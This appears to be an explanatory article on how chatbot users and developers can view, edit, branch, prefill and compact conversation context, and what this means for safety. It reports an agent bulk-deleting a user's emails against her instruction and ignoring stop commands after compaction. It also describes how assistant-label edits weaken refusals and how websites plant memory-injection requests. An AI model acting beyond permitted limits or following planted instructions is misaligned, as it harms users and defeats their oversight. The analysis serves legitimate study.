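# User control over conversation context and AI safety

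## What is conversation context, and who can change it?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and continues it. The model's context is everything it takes in for one reply: the company's instructions, the earlier messages, any documents or search results, and notes saved from past chats. The reply depends only on this context, the model's fixed parameters, and some randomness in how the software picks each word.

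Whoever can change the context can change the reply, and products differ considerably in how much of it they let people change. A ChatGPT user can reword an earlier question. A programmer who pays for access to a model may also be able to write the model's side of the conversation. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can change any part of the context.

This control matters for safety in two ways. Users can be harmed, as when a person acts on a mistaken answer or follows advice that a hidden instruction has slanted. Users can also misuse a model, as when a person gets it to help hurt someone else. A single button can reduce one kind of harm while increasing the other.

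### The model keeps no record

A language model retains nothing between requests. When a person types a second message, the software sends the first message, the first reply and the second message together, and the model processes the whole text from the start. OpenAI's developer guide describes each text request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history every time. In its examples, a lone greeting to Claude is billed as 12 input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while a request that repeats the greeting, adds Claude's "Hello!" and asks a new question is billed as 30.

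The developer sends a list of turns. Each turn is one message with a label: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, or "system" for the company or developer. The list usually starts with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions. The provider's software joins the turns into one long text, with markers to show where each turn begins and whose it is. The model then continues that text from the start of a new assistant turn.

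The labels matter because Anthropic, like other developers, trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns. But an assistant turn has the same label whether the model or a person wrote it.

### The parts that users seldom see

The context usually holds more than the messages and replies shown in a chat window. It can include a system prompt, which is often hidden from the user. An app with a memory feature adds notes from earlier conversations, and an app that can search the web or open files adds the text those tools return. On recent Claude models, Anthropic also lets developers add a system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the system prompt at the top. The user would learn of this message only if the developer chose to show it.

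The context can also contain less of the conversation than the screen shows. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens per request, and apps may set a lower limit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, the limit for the fast version of the model in June 2026 was 16,000 tokens for free users, 32,000 for Plus subscribers and 128,000 for Pro subscribers. To stay under the limit, software can drop old turns or replace them with a summary, which developers call compaction. The user can then still scroll up to messages that the model receives only in summary or not at all.

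Conversation context can also include thinking blocks, which record the reasoning a model produces before it answers. They come back with the reply, and the developer's software returns them in later requests. OpenAI encrypts its version by default and asks developers to send every item back. Anthropic leaves the readable part of the block empty unless the developer requests a summary, and requires developers who are using tools to return the block unaltered. Developers can therefore store a whole conversation without being able to read all of it. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude answers a multiple-choice question with the letter C, but the developer is billed for 32 output tokens, mostly for reasoning they did not see.

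### Eight operations on one conversation

An invented conversation shows what each kind of control does. A company uses its system prompt to tell the model to use metric units. A cook asks for a soup recipe for four people, and the model replies with leek and potato soup, finished with cream. The cook then mentions a guest who avoids dairy and asks what could replace the cream. The model suggests oat milk. The table shows what the model receives after each operation on these four turns. The instruction about metric units always comes first.

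| Operation | What the person does | What the model receives for its next reply |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing | Reads the full context, including the metric instruction | The same text as before, plus whatever the cook asks next |
| Editing a user turn | Changes "four people" to "ten people" in the first message | In a typical app, the request for ten and nothing after it. Through a programming interface, the later turns can stay, so a request for ten stands above a recipe for four |
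| Editing an assistant turn | Changes "oat milk" to "coconut milk" in the last reply, then asks how much to use | All four turns, with coconut milk now recommended under the model's label, then the new question |
| Deleting | Removes the message about dairy, then asks how long the soup keeps | The soup request, the cream recipe, an oat-milk suggestion that answers nothing, then the new question |
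| Branching | Returns to the recipe and asks, in a second chat, for a spicier version | The soup request, the recipe and the request for spice. The first chat keeps all four turns |
| Rollback | Returns to the recipe in the same chat, discards the dairy exchange and asks for a spicier version | The soup request, the recipe and the request for spice |
| Regeneration | Asks for another answer to the dairy question | The soup request, the recipe and the dairy question, without the oat-milk answer |
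| Prefill | Supplies "Use 200 millilitres of" as the start of the answer to the dairy question | The soup request, the recipe, the dairy question and those four words, which the model continues |

Branching and rollback give the model identical text, so any difference in safety between them must come from how they affect the user. Only branching keeps the old path available for comparison. Neither necessarily clears stored memory. If the app has saved a note that a guest avoids dairy, that note can return to the context even after the cook discards the turn it came from.

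Two of the operations change how the model appears to have behaved without changing its words. If somebody changes the first message to ten people but leaves the old recipe in place, the model seems to have misjudged the quantities. Deletion can even create a reply that the model never gave. According to Anthropic's older developer reference, the company's interface combines consecutive turns with the same label, so deleting the dairy question joins the cream recipe and the oat-milk suggestion into a single reply. An edited history, meaning a record in which somebody has changed or invented an earlier turn, can mislead through what it leaves out.

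Prefill differs from other ways of changing the context because it acts on a reply that does not exist yet. The person writes the opening words and the model writes the rest. In an earlier guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, Anthropic recommended it for routine uses such as forcing a data format, skipping a preamble or keeping a role-play character consistent. Anthropic's interface now accepts a prefill only for Claude 4.5 and older models.

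### Who holds the history

Most of these operations come down to sending a different list of turns, so the practical question is who keeps the list.

Developers who build on a programming interface usually keep the conversation themselves, which is called client-held history. Their software stores the conversation and resends it, and can change anything readable in between. Anthropic tells developers, "Earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude," and its sample code includes an assistant turn written by hand.

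Both companies will also store the conversation on request. OpenAI keeps individual responses for 30 days by default, so a developer can continue from one by giving its identifier. It also keeps conversation objects, which have no 30-day limit. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, with threads that expire five minutes after the last request. Storage reduces how much data the developer has to send, but it doesn't give the model a memory, and OpenAI still bills every earlier token in the chain as new input. The developer also keeps control, because they can at any time go back to sending a list of messages they wrote themselves.

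A person can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, without a provider. Their own software assembles the text, so they can perform all eight operations and also change the system prompt, the role markers and the model's reasoning. No company can reject a prefill or notice an invented turn. Any caution the model shows must come from its training or from safeguards the person chooses to add.

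Consumer apps give users limited control over conversation context. The company stores the conversation (server-held history), and users can change it only through the controls the company provides, which changed a lot in 2026.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini allow

ChatGPT users had long been able to edit their own messages when OpenAI added a "Branch in new chat" button to the web version in September 2025. The button copies the conversation up to a chosen message into a new chat and leaves the original intact, according to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT’s new branching feature is a good reminder* (2025). TechRadar's *The ChatGPT app just got a big upgrade on iOS and Android* reports that phone users got the feature nearly three months later.

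In April 2026, users protested on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Restore the Ability to Edit All Messages in ChatGPT*, that they could no longer edit any message except their latest. AI Productivity, a site that collects news about AI tools, reported that OpenAI had disclosed the limit only on a help page. By June, OpenAI had removed the limit from that page, which now said that users could edit any of their messages, retry any response and branch from an earlier reply.

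Returning to an older version has been less reliable. After an edit, ChatGPT normally keeps the previous path and shows a small, easily missed counter for switching between the two. In *Conversation rewound after editing a prompt*, wthrhonda211 reported that more than 300 messages had vanished, and a reply explained that they were on another branch. In August 2026 the counter began to disappear when people reloaded the page, according to *Urgent regression* (2026). A contributor to *Please restore the previous chat-branch and prompt-navigation behaviour* advised others to request a data export, which should still contain every branch. Some of this may be due to experiments. A reply in *Why did ChatGPT make editing worse?* pointed to signs in the app's code that OpenAI was testing different editing features on different groups of users. If so, two people could have had different controls on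 the same day.

It is unclear what control ChatGPT gives users over context at the end of 2026, because OpenAI's last clear account of editing and branching dates from June. The October version of that help article, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, has no section on either feature, and OpenAI's November index of help articles, *ChatGPT*, lists none devoted to them. These omissions are weak evidence that the features were removed. In July, users could not delete a single message. Bharat_Chourasiya asked for that option in *Delete individual messages*, along with a way to redact names and passwords. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI's staff confirmed that users could delete only a whole chat, including one made by branching, and suggested copying the harmless parts into a new chat and deleting the old one.

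Anthropic's help centre mentions message edits and retries in Claude's app but gives little detail. *What the Edit Button Actually Does in ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (Artificial Ideas, 2026) describes them more fully. Claude drafted the page, so it deserves some caution, though Artificial Ideas reports checking it in May 2026. According to the page, a notice below the editing box reads, "Editing this message will create a new conversation branch." The user can then move between versions with arrows, and the model receives only the branch on display.

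Gemini's edit button is the riskiest of the three for users who might want the original back. Google's *Use Gemini Apps* explains that Gemini produces a new response when a user edits a prompt. Artificial Ideas found in May that the old message and reply then disappeared, with no arrows to recover them. Regeneration is also more limited, because Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps* restricts it to the most recent response. However, Jetstream's *Long-Awaited Update* (2026) reported that Google began adding its own "Branch in new chat" on 22 April 2026, so users can branch before editing.

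None of the three companies describes a general control for rewriting the model's earlier replies, but a few features come close. In 2024, Lifehacker reported that Gemini users could rework selected parts of an answer, which Google then labelled "Draft modified by user". ChatGPT lets people edit drafts inside OpenAI's "writing blocks". Since March 2026, according to Google's *Release Notes* (2026), people have been able to upload a ZIP file of their chat history from another company's app and continue those chats in Gemini. The file is on the user's own computer before the upload, so the history is temporarily client-held. The notes don't cover whether Google checks it for changes, or whether the imported replies reach the model under the assistant label.

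### Seeing, rewording and putting words in the model's mouth

These controls amount to three different powers, and arguments about "editable context" go wrong when they lump them together.

Viewing the context does not by itself change the AI's replies, but it can affect what the user does next. A user may notice an outdated memory or an instruction they did not know about. Someone with bad intentions may search that instruction for loopholes.

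Letting users edit their own messages gives them little new power, since they could already open a new chat and ask the reworded question there. Editing does make it easier to try again, because the useful earlier turns stay in place, and this helps people probing a refusal as well as ordinary users. Branching, rollback and regeneration also add little, because they only let users choose among things that they and the model actually said. Consumer apps keep this true for edits by removing the replies that followed the old wording, so the model doesn't see an old answer paired with a new question.

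Changing what the model appears to have said gives a person more power than writing user messages does. Text typed into an ordinary chat box arrives under the user label, and a model can treat it as a request to weigh, whereas text under the assistant label looks like something the model has already decided. A person who can write under the assistant label can make the model seem to have agreed to a plan or begun an answer that it would have declined to begin. This can weaken refusals because a model tends to continue in line with its own earlier words. The same access also has honest uses, since a developer may want to correct a wrong quantity in an old reply before the error spreads through the rest of the conversation. Both edits are the same operation in software, so a provider that wants to allow corrections but block invented agreements has to judge the inserted text itself.

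## What do studies of undo, version history and branching show?

Correcting a wrong quantity in an old reply is a new form of the editing people have done in word processors for decades. Researchers were publishing formal models of undo by 1984, and since 2025 several groups have built and tested similar controls for chatbots. Most of their findings concern convenience. People say a conversation is easier to manage when they can branch or edit it, and in one simulation the answers got slightly better. None of the five chat studies described below measured whether the controls made anyone safer.

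### What "going back" can mean

Undo matters because a small slip can do a lot of damage. *Alas I am Undone* (Dix, Mancini and Levialdi, 1996) gives the example of a writer who selects a whole document to change its font and accidentally presses the delete key. The software can't forbid this, since people sometimes want to delete large chunks of text, so it has to help them recover from mistakes.

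The textbook *Human-Computer Interaction* distinguishes two ways of recovering from a mistake. In forward recovery, a person accepts the current state and works from there. In backward recovery, they return to an earlier state before going on. A cook who tells a chatbot "Sorry, I meant ten people" is recovering forward, and a cook who edits the original message is recovering backward. Only backward recovery removes the mistake from the context. But sometimes only forward recovery is possible, as when a house of cards has fallen, which is the textbook's example, or when the cook has already served the soup.

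Abowd and Dix (1992) concluded in *Giving undo attention* that designers should treat undo as an intention of the user that the software supports, rather than as a command to implement. On this view, an undo button that works exactly as specified has still failed if it leaves people in a state they didn't want.

Most undo buttons are linear, which means they reverse the latest action, then the one before it. *User Recovery and Reversal in Interactive Systems* (Archer, Conway and Schneider, 1984) models this with three lists: everything the user has done, the commands currently in effect, and the commands the user has undone but could still restore. *Reflections on Undo* (Mancini, Dix and Levialdi) illustrates the model with a two-word document.

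| The user's latest action | Everything done so far | Commands that count | Commands available for redo | Text on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types "hi" | type "hi" | type "hi" | none | hi |
| Types "everybody" | type "hi", type "everybody" | type "hi", type "everybody" | none | hi everybody |
| Presses undo | type "hi", type "everybody", undo | type "hi" | type "everybody" | hi |
| Presses redo | type "hi", type "everybody", undo, redo | type "hi", type "everybody" | none | hi everybody |

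The same scheme fits a chat. The context corresponds to the commands still in effect, because the model receives only the turns the user has not rolled back. Rolled-back turns may remain on another branch, where the user can restore them. The complete record is separate from both, and the user may never see it.

Even linear undo is harder to define than it looks. Mancini and colleagues explain why undo can't always cancel whatever came just before it, including another undo, unless the system has at most two states. If two commands, A and B, would change a document in different ways, undo must restore the original document after either one. A second undo must then cancel the first, producing the result of A in one case and the result of B in the other. But in both cases the user is pressing the same button on the same document, so the two results would have to be identical.

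Real software avoids the problem by storing extra history that does not appear in the document. Its designers must then decide whether a second undo goes further back or restores what the first one removed, and programs differ on this. In experiments that Mancini and colleagues cite, experienced Microsoft Word users had great difficulty working out what undo would do in some situations.

Selective undo lets a person remove one earlier action while keeping everything after it, but later actions may depend on the one removed. Prakash and Knister (1992) found this problem in shared documents, where two people may have interleaved their work in the same passage. Removing one person's changes may then make no sense unless the other's are removed too. Chats have the same problem, as in the soup example, where the oat-milk suggestion was left behind.

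A history can also branch. If someone goes back three steps and then does something new, two versions continue from that point, the old one and the new one. Some systems keep both, but Word 6, Microsoft's word processor from the 1990s, discarded the old one. Dix and colleagues note that a branching history is complicated to show on screen. Today's chatbots differ in the same way, and Gemini's edit button works more like Word 6 than ChatGPT's or Claude's does.

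### Does easy reversal make people less careful?

Dix and colleagues thought that undo could create risks. People who know they can go back try more things, which is a benefit of undo, but they also make more mistakes as a result. This is fine as long as undo always works. In Word 5.1 it nearly always did, but switching to outline view disabled it. A writer who relied on undo could therefore lose text that a more cautious writer, with no undo at all, would never have put at risk.

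Word 6 fixed that fault and allowed 100 steps of undo, but this introduced a new problem. A writer who scrolls too far down the undo menu can take the document back to a blank page. They can still redo everything at that point, but if they accidentally press the space bar, the program treats the space as a new action and permanently discards the list of commands available for redo. Dix and colleagues suggested that software should ask for confirmation after a large undo, as it does before other dangerous actions.

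Their argument rests on examples, but experiments with puzzles offer some support for the part about behaviour. *Planning and the user interface* (O'Hara and Payne, 1999) reports three experiments on the idea that people plan more when each move takes more effort. In puzzle experiments of this kind, people who needed several keystrokes for a move, instead of one, reacted less to what was on the screen and worked more from a plan. Earlier work by O'Hara and Payne found that making errors harder to reverse could improve learning.

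I would expect some of this to carry over to chat, where a new attempt costs one click.

But a puzzle has a known goal, and the player can see when a move has failed, whereas someone asking a chatbot about a medicine may get no sign that an answer is wrong. Planning less isn't always a mistake either, because when trying something takes almost no effort, it may be the quickest way to find out what works.

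When going back is difficult, people settle for answers they know are flawed. For *Conversations in Space*, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who used chatbots intensively at work. One said that when an answer was 90% right, they were scared to ask for changes in case the model ruined the rest. Seven of the eight edited the model's output by hand rather than ask for a revision.

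The closest thing to an experiment on version history in AI chat comes from programming. *Choose Your Own Adventure* (Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo, 2026) describes EvoGraph, a code editor add-on that saves a snapshot of the code and the conversation whenever the developer prompts the AI or applies its changes. It draws the snapshots as a graph. Clicking a snapshot restores both the code and the chat, and new work from there forms a branch. Developers can also compare or merge two snapshots.

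Twenty developers each spent 25 minutes adding features to one small web application with EvoGraph and 25 minutes on another with an ordinary chat assistant. With the chat assistant, they could go back only by editing an earlier message, which erased what came after it. The researchers balanced the order of tools and tasks, and called the tools "v1" and "v2" so participants would be less likely to guess which one they were meant to prefer.

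Participants rated the work as less demanding with EvoGraph, and especially less frustrating. They also found it easier to explore alternatives and trace changes. One made three versions of a weather chart, looked at each in the browser and kept the best. With the ordinary assistant, another stopped while still unhappy with a design, unsure that the AI could improve it. A third scrolled back through the chat, reverted too far and lost working code, much like the accident Dix and colleagues had described thirty years earlier.

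So version history probably encourages exploration, but its effect on how carefully people work is much less clear, because Exarhakos and colleagues did not assess code quality. Some participants said the graph made them think harder about what the AI had done, but they made little use of the review mode, which marked the lines the AI had written. The researchers attributed this to the short tasks and to the AI having written most of the code anyway. The gap between the tools was also larger in the second task, possibly because participants had by then worked out what the study was about.

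According to Thimbleby (1991), undo is useful only if the user knows they have made a mistake and the mistake can be undone. Chatbots can fail both conditions. A wrong answer may read as well as a right one, and a retry button doesn't help a user who hasn't noticed the error. Users can also lose the ability to return to an earlier version, as happened when ChatGPT's version counter began to disappear. This put people most at risk if they had edited freely because they could easily go back.

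### How old mistakes stay in a chat

Barry and Hines (2026), in *Mutable Transcripts*, asked 17 people about their chatbot habits, and 16 said they correct a chatbot by sending another message. Only six edited the earlier message directly. A follow-up leaves the mistake in the context, along with every answer the model based on it. Barry and Hines call the result context pollution, in which outdated, contradictory or irrelevant material builds up in a conversation and keeps influencing the replies after the user has moved on.

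In one of their test tasks, the user asks for Ireland's GDP in 2021 and then for its largest categories. The user next says they meant Iceland, and then that they meant 2022. After only eight turns, more than half of the conversation's text concerns the wrong country or the wrong year. The text the model receives with the next question depends on how the user made the corrections.

| Method of correction | What the model receives, before the next question |
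|---|---|
| Sending follow-up messages | All eight turns, including the answers about Ireland |
| Sending follow-ups, then branching from the last reply | The same eight turns |
| Rewording the first question in a typical app | A question about Iceland in 2022 and a new answer. The question about categories has gone |
| Rewriting the whole transcript | Four turns: both questions and both answers, now about Iceland in 2022 |

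Barry and Hines criticise branching because it preserves the earlier context instead of revising it. This is true when the branch starts after the mistake, because the new conversation copies everything above the branching point. A branch that starts before the mistake leaves it out, but also leaves out all the useful work that came later. This hardly matters in a two-question chat, but if the mistake is in the second of sixty messages, the user has to either keep it or lose the fifty-eight messages that follow.

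Editing the transcript is meant to remove the error and keep the rest. This is selective undo, so it has to account for dependencies between turns. For example, if the first question changes from Ireland to Iceland, the later answers about Ireland no longer fit. Barry and Hines rely on the model to handle these dependencies. In their prototype, the user switches to an "Edit History" mode and types an instruction, such as a request to change the country. The software sends the instruction and the full transcript to Gemini 2.5, which returns a new transcript that replaces the old one. They write this as T′ = f(T, e), where T is the old transcript, e is the instruction and T′ is the new transcript.

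The function f is a language model, so it can apply the instruction incorrectly or unevenly. It may also change any turn, including the model's own, so the transcript can show a calm exchange about Iceland that never took place in that form. This works for someone who wants a clean working document, but not for someone who later needs a record of the model's original replies.

### Do people prefer an editable transcript?

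The 17 participants tried both an ordinary chat and the editable one on three tasks: correcting an early mistake, adding a constraint to the whole conversation, and removing a distraction. After each task they answered five questions on a seven-point scale. They rated the editable version better on all five. They thought its transcript was cleaner and its current assumptions clearer, found corrections easier, felt more confident that the chatbot would follow the updated constraints, and were less inclined to start a new chat. Fifteen of the 17 said they would use the feature in a real product.

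These ratings have several limitations. Fifteen of the 17 participants worked in research or software development. Scripts told participants which mistake to make and when to correct it, and they knew which version had the new feature. The statistical tests also treated each person's three tasks as separate observations, so 17 people were counted more like 51. But the preference held whichever version people tried first, so order alone is unlikely to explain it.

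A more basic limit is that Barry and Hines compared their prototype with an ordinary chat, where people corrected themselves in follow-up messages, and not with the edit and branch buttons that ChatGPT and Claude already had. The study therefore supports editing over adding corrections, but provides little evidence on whether editing is better than branching.

They also compared transcripts, using one pair of conversations for each task. On average, editing cut the transcript from 8 turns to 4 and from 581 tokens to 238. In the ordinary chats, 71% of the tokens belonged to turns that a later correction had replaced. The most extreme case was removing a distraction, where the share was 92% and the transcript shrank from 712 tokens to 66.

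Much of this reduction occurs because every correction in an ordinary chat adds a message and a reply, while an edit adds neither. The counts also cover only the finished transcript, not the text the model generates each time it rewrites the conversation. Most importantly, nobody checked whether the rewritten answers were accurate. Some participants noticed that rewriting could remove useful information, and they wanted a way to compare versions or restore the old one.

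### Does a cleaner context improve the answers?

Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari (2025), in *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, tested answer quality directly, though without human users. Their system, ContextBranch, is modeled on the version control tools programmers use. It can save a conversation at a chosen point, start separate branches from there, switch between them, and copy selected messages from one branch to another.

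The researchers wrote 30 software scenarios, each in three stages. A developer first explains a problem, such as a dashboard that takes several seconds to load. The developer then raises three unrelated topics, such as whether to change the programming language of the website's front end, and finally returns to the original problem with a question that adds a new constraint. In the linear version, the model received the whole conversation. In the branched version, the three digressions were on separate branches, and the model received only the original discussion and the last question.

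Branching cut the context from 31 messages to 13, a reduction of 58%. The researchers had planted 18 messages of digression and the branches left out exactly those 18, so the study's design determined the size of the reduction. We can't infer from it how much branching would shorten a real user's context.

The effect on the answers was small. A version of GPT-4 from early 2024 wrote them, and a separate session of the same model graded them from 1 to 10 without knowing which condition they came from. The overall score rose from 8.46 to 8.67, or 2.5%. The model stayed more on topic and made better use of the earlier discussion, but its accuracy score rose only from 9.03 to 9.07, which could easily be due to chance. Answers improved in twenty scenarios, stayed the same in nine and got slightly worse in one.

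In one of the scenarios that improved most, a developer on a small team asks for a practical first step towards tidying a 600-line piece of code that mixes too many jobs together. With the digressions in its context, the model also discussed moving to a different database and setting up live notifications. When the digressions were removed, it concentrated on breaking up the code, and the score rose by 13.2%. In the nine scenarios with no change, the final question often restated everything the model needed, or the digressions were so clearly separate that GPT-4 ignored them.

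This fits with other evidence that models do worse when a task unfolds over many turns. But GPT-4 is now very old, and newer models may be better at ignoring digressions. A model grading text written by a similar model may also share that model's blind spots, especially on accuracy. The digressions were irrelevant by design, so the experiment did not test what happens when a user branches away from something that turns out to matter, such as a warning.

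Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari did not test the part of their system most like editing, a function that copies messages between branches. The function inserts the copied message after the shared history and before the receiving branch's later turns. The model wrote that message in another conversation, so the new record places it at a point where it never appeared. The system is supposed to reject a copied reply that contradicts its new surroundings, but a misleading record can still be coherent and pass this check.

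### What happens when people use branches for real work?

Amin and colleagues gave 24 people a branching chatbot, CanvasConvo, to use for five days. It shows each conversation both as an ordinary chat and as a map, where each message is a point and each branch is a separate area. Participants completed one assigned task and otherwise used the chatbot for their own writing, planning, programming and study.

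Participants liked the system, giving it an average score of 78.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, against a usual benchmark of 68. 96% found it easy to revisit earlier parts of a conversation. But there was no comparison group, and most participants were experienced users of AI. They created 79 branches, a little over three each, though the set task had encouraged them to make several. They opened branches 93 times, according to the logs. Some of those were probably branches they had just made, so the researchers declined to conclude that participants often went back to old ones.

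Most activity stayed in the ordinary chat. One participant never used the map and kept scrolling out of habit, and another found it confusing to switch between the two views. People also had trouble bringing their branches back together, and one wanted a way to merge two ideas.

The finding most relevant to safety may be that one participant could create branches but "didn't know what the branch knows and what it doesn't know." In CanvasConvo, a branch copied the conversation up to the branching point and nothing from sibling branches. Someone who misunderstands this could mention an allergy on one branch and assume that the model will take it into account on another. Stored memory could lead users to make the opposite mistake and assume that the model can't use something on a branch when it can.

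Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-Initiative Context*, tried to solve this by showing people what was in the context. Their system, Contextify, draws a map of the conversation. On the map, users can switch any message on or off for the next reply, edit it, or move to another branch. The AI can suggest a new branch but creates it only if the user agrees. Six people used Contextify for one 15-minute product design task and ChatGPT for another.

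Participants said that seeing the context gave them a greater sense of control than being able to change it. One said they could finally tell what information the model was receiving. Participants also gave reasons such a feature might go unused. Opening a new chat was easier for a short task, and two participants said they would branch more often if something prompted them to. Another worried that a system full of helpful suggestions would reduce people to clicking "accept" and leave them with an "empty head".

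Users may have felt more in control than they were. In Contextify, a background process passed summaries between the main conversation and its branches, and the researchers deliberately kept this summarising out of the interface. A user could therefore see on the map that a message was off without knowing that a summary of it might still reach the model. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that people can see what the model receives but not which parts of it the model uses. No map of the context can show this.

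### Why usability results say little about safety

Studies in this area often use the word "safe", usually to mean that people won't lose their work. Exarhakos and colleagues write of "safe exploration" because developers can return to an earlier version. Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari list "injection safety" among their system's properties, meaning that a conversation stays coherent after a message is copied into it. Neither phrase refers to harm from what the AI says or does.

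Four of the five chat studies asked people how the tools felt to use. Their answers consistently suggest that experienced users like being able to branch, compare and edit. The other study measured answer quality and found a small gain in focus but no clear gain in accuracy. None of the five counted harmful outcomes, tested whether people could misuse the controls, or checked whether users could detect a deceptive reply or a hidden instruction. Barry and Hines say they set security aside, but they mention that an attacker could use editable history to rewrite or disguise earlier context.

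A cleaner context could plausibly lead to a safer answer. Suppose the cook's guest has a serious dairy allergy, and the recipe with cream is still in the conversation when the cook asks for a shopping list. The model might put cream on the list. Rewriting the transcript to remove the old recipe would remove that risk. But if the cook asks the model to "remove the discussion about cream", the rewrite might also delete the mention of the allergy. The transcript would look tidy, so the cook would have no reason to check it. Which outcome is more common depends on how accurately models rewrite conversations, and none of the studies measured that.

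Participants in the study by Barry and Hines were more confident that the chatbot would respect their updated constraints in a long conversation, but they never had such a conversation. Their confidence is useful if the chatbot does respect the constraints, but it could make people check less if the chatbot doesn't, and questionnaire answers don't show which is the case.

These studies also included only participants doing legitimate work, so the convenience ratings don't show how much the same tools would help someone trying to get past a refusal.

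Researchers could learn more by repeating the EvoGraph study with faults planted in the AI's code, then counting how many remain with and without version history and how long developers spend looking for them. If people with version history left more faults in place, that would directly support the old worry that undo makes people careless. If they caught more, that would be a reason to make history visible for safety as well as convenience. Researchers could also plant an outdated instruction in a chat's context and record how many users notice it before acting on the answer.

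## Does seeing the context help people catch errors and hidden influence?

Without experiments of that kind, the case for showing people the context rests on a simple argument and on incidents in which hidden faults did real damage. It is less clear from these incidents whether ordinary users would have found the faults if they had been able to look.

### Why looking might help

A fault in the context can spoil an answer without leaving any sign in the answer. Suppose the cook's chatbot recommends a brand of stock. The brand may be good, or a recipe website may have planted an instruction to recommend it. The recommendation reads the same either way, but someone who can read the context can tell the two cases apart.

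A cook who reads the context might also find a wrong assumption, such as four diners instead of ten, or a stale memory, such as a note about a guest who came last month. They might notice that a summary left out an allergy, though missing information is probably the hardest fault to spot. Once they know about a fault, they can usually correct it in their next message.

For this to work, the display has to include the fault, the cook has to look in time, and the cook has to recognise what is wrong. The chances multiply:

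P(caught) = P(shown) × P(looks, if shown) × P(recognises it, if they look)

With invented figures of 80%, 25% and 50%, the cook catches one fault in ten. A complete display would raise this only to one in eight, while getting twice as many people to look would raise it to one in five.

The argument covers only influence that passes through the context. A company can also change how a model behaves by changing its parameters, and seeing the context would not reveal that.

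### Instructions that vanish from long conversations

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting emails in bulk. She sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued, so she ran to her computer to shut it down. Yue explained that the same request had worked on a small test inbox, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied to his blog. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. Yue called this a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

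She had taken more care than most users would. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had already gone through the agent's instruction files and deleted every "be proactive" line she could find. So Yue had inspected and edited one part of the context, but if she was right about the cause, the fault was in another part.

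An experiment suggests she was probably right. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, ran a similar inbox task 100 times with an open-weight OpenAI model. While the full conversation was in its context, the agent never deleted anything without permission. After compaction, a scripted user told it to continue, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the user's constraint, and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had left it out.

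A user who read the summary before typing "continue" could therefore have found the problem in three-quarters of the sessions. In one of those sessions, the summary had changed a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails. I think most people would notice that change, but the experiment had no human participants, so this is a guess.

The problem also occurs outside email. In larger tests covering chat, tool use and research tasks, Wang and colleagues found that compaction methods kept an average of 17% of the instructions that limit how a model may do its job. Results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model tested, kept 98% in its best case and under 7% in its worst.

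Users get little warning when compaction drops their instructions, because the agent continues to work on the right task. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. When the researchers forced compaction at different points in benchmark tasks, the scores barely changed, yet on average about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

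A summary can also mislead through what it keeps. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary restates the session in another voice. This can change what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be. A user who skims the summary might see a plan to delete old newsletters and forget that it was only a suggestion.

### Memories that users did not write

Stored memory is harder to check than a conversation, because people mostly don't write it. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT records of 80 people, who requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the memories without an explicit request. The researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some phrased differently. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*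 (2026) gives almost the same figure, 95%, for 7,051 memory updates.

Most of the memories were faithful, with 84% based directly on what users had said. But even an accurate memory can go out of date or apply only some of the time. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, a participant said they wanted something iced to cool down, and the companion still reminded them not to have anything cold.

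Some companies plant memories in people's AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) found websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request included both a call for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests like this in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies, all real businesses and some in health and finance. The researchers counted attempts, and success varied between assistants and over time, so the figures don't show how many people received slanted advice.

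A planted memory can appear in the user's list of saved memories, so being able to see the list should help users catch it. Microsoft advises people to check the list and remove anything they don't remember creating. But if ChatGPT saves 96% of memories without being asked, users won't remember creating nearly every entry, and an unfamiliar one is little reason for suspicion. Users would need to know where each memory came from.

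Software can do part of this checking. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype memory system against 360 attempts to influence an agent through planted memories. The agent resisted 40% of them without any checks, and 89% when a language model screened each memory before storage and again before use. This screening requires no effort from the user, but about one attack in nine still worked.

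Memory displays have become more detailed but are still incomplete. In 2025, ChatGPT was adding a summary of past chats to each new conversation without showing it to the user, Willison reported, citing an investigation by Johann Rehberger. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a button under personalised replies that lists the memories, past chats or files behind them. OpenAI acknowledged that the list might not show everything that shaped an answer, VentureBeat noted. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* repeats this warning and adds that the separate memory summary can leave out details. When a user turns memory off, OpenAI may still use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

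Asking a model what it remembers is not an adequate substitute for seeing its context. Goel and colleagues asked agents with five kinds of memory what they remembered, and the answers scored between 66% and 84% for accuracy and completeness. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers had not checked its grades against human judgements.

### What Anthropic changed without users seeing it

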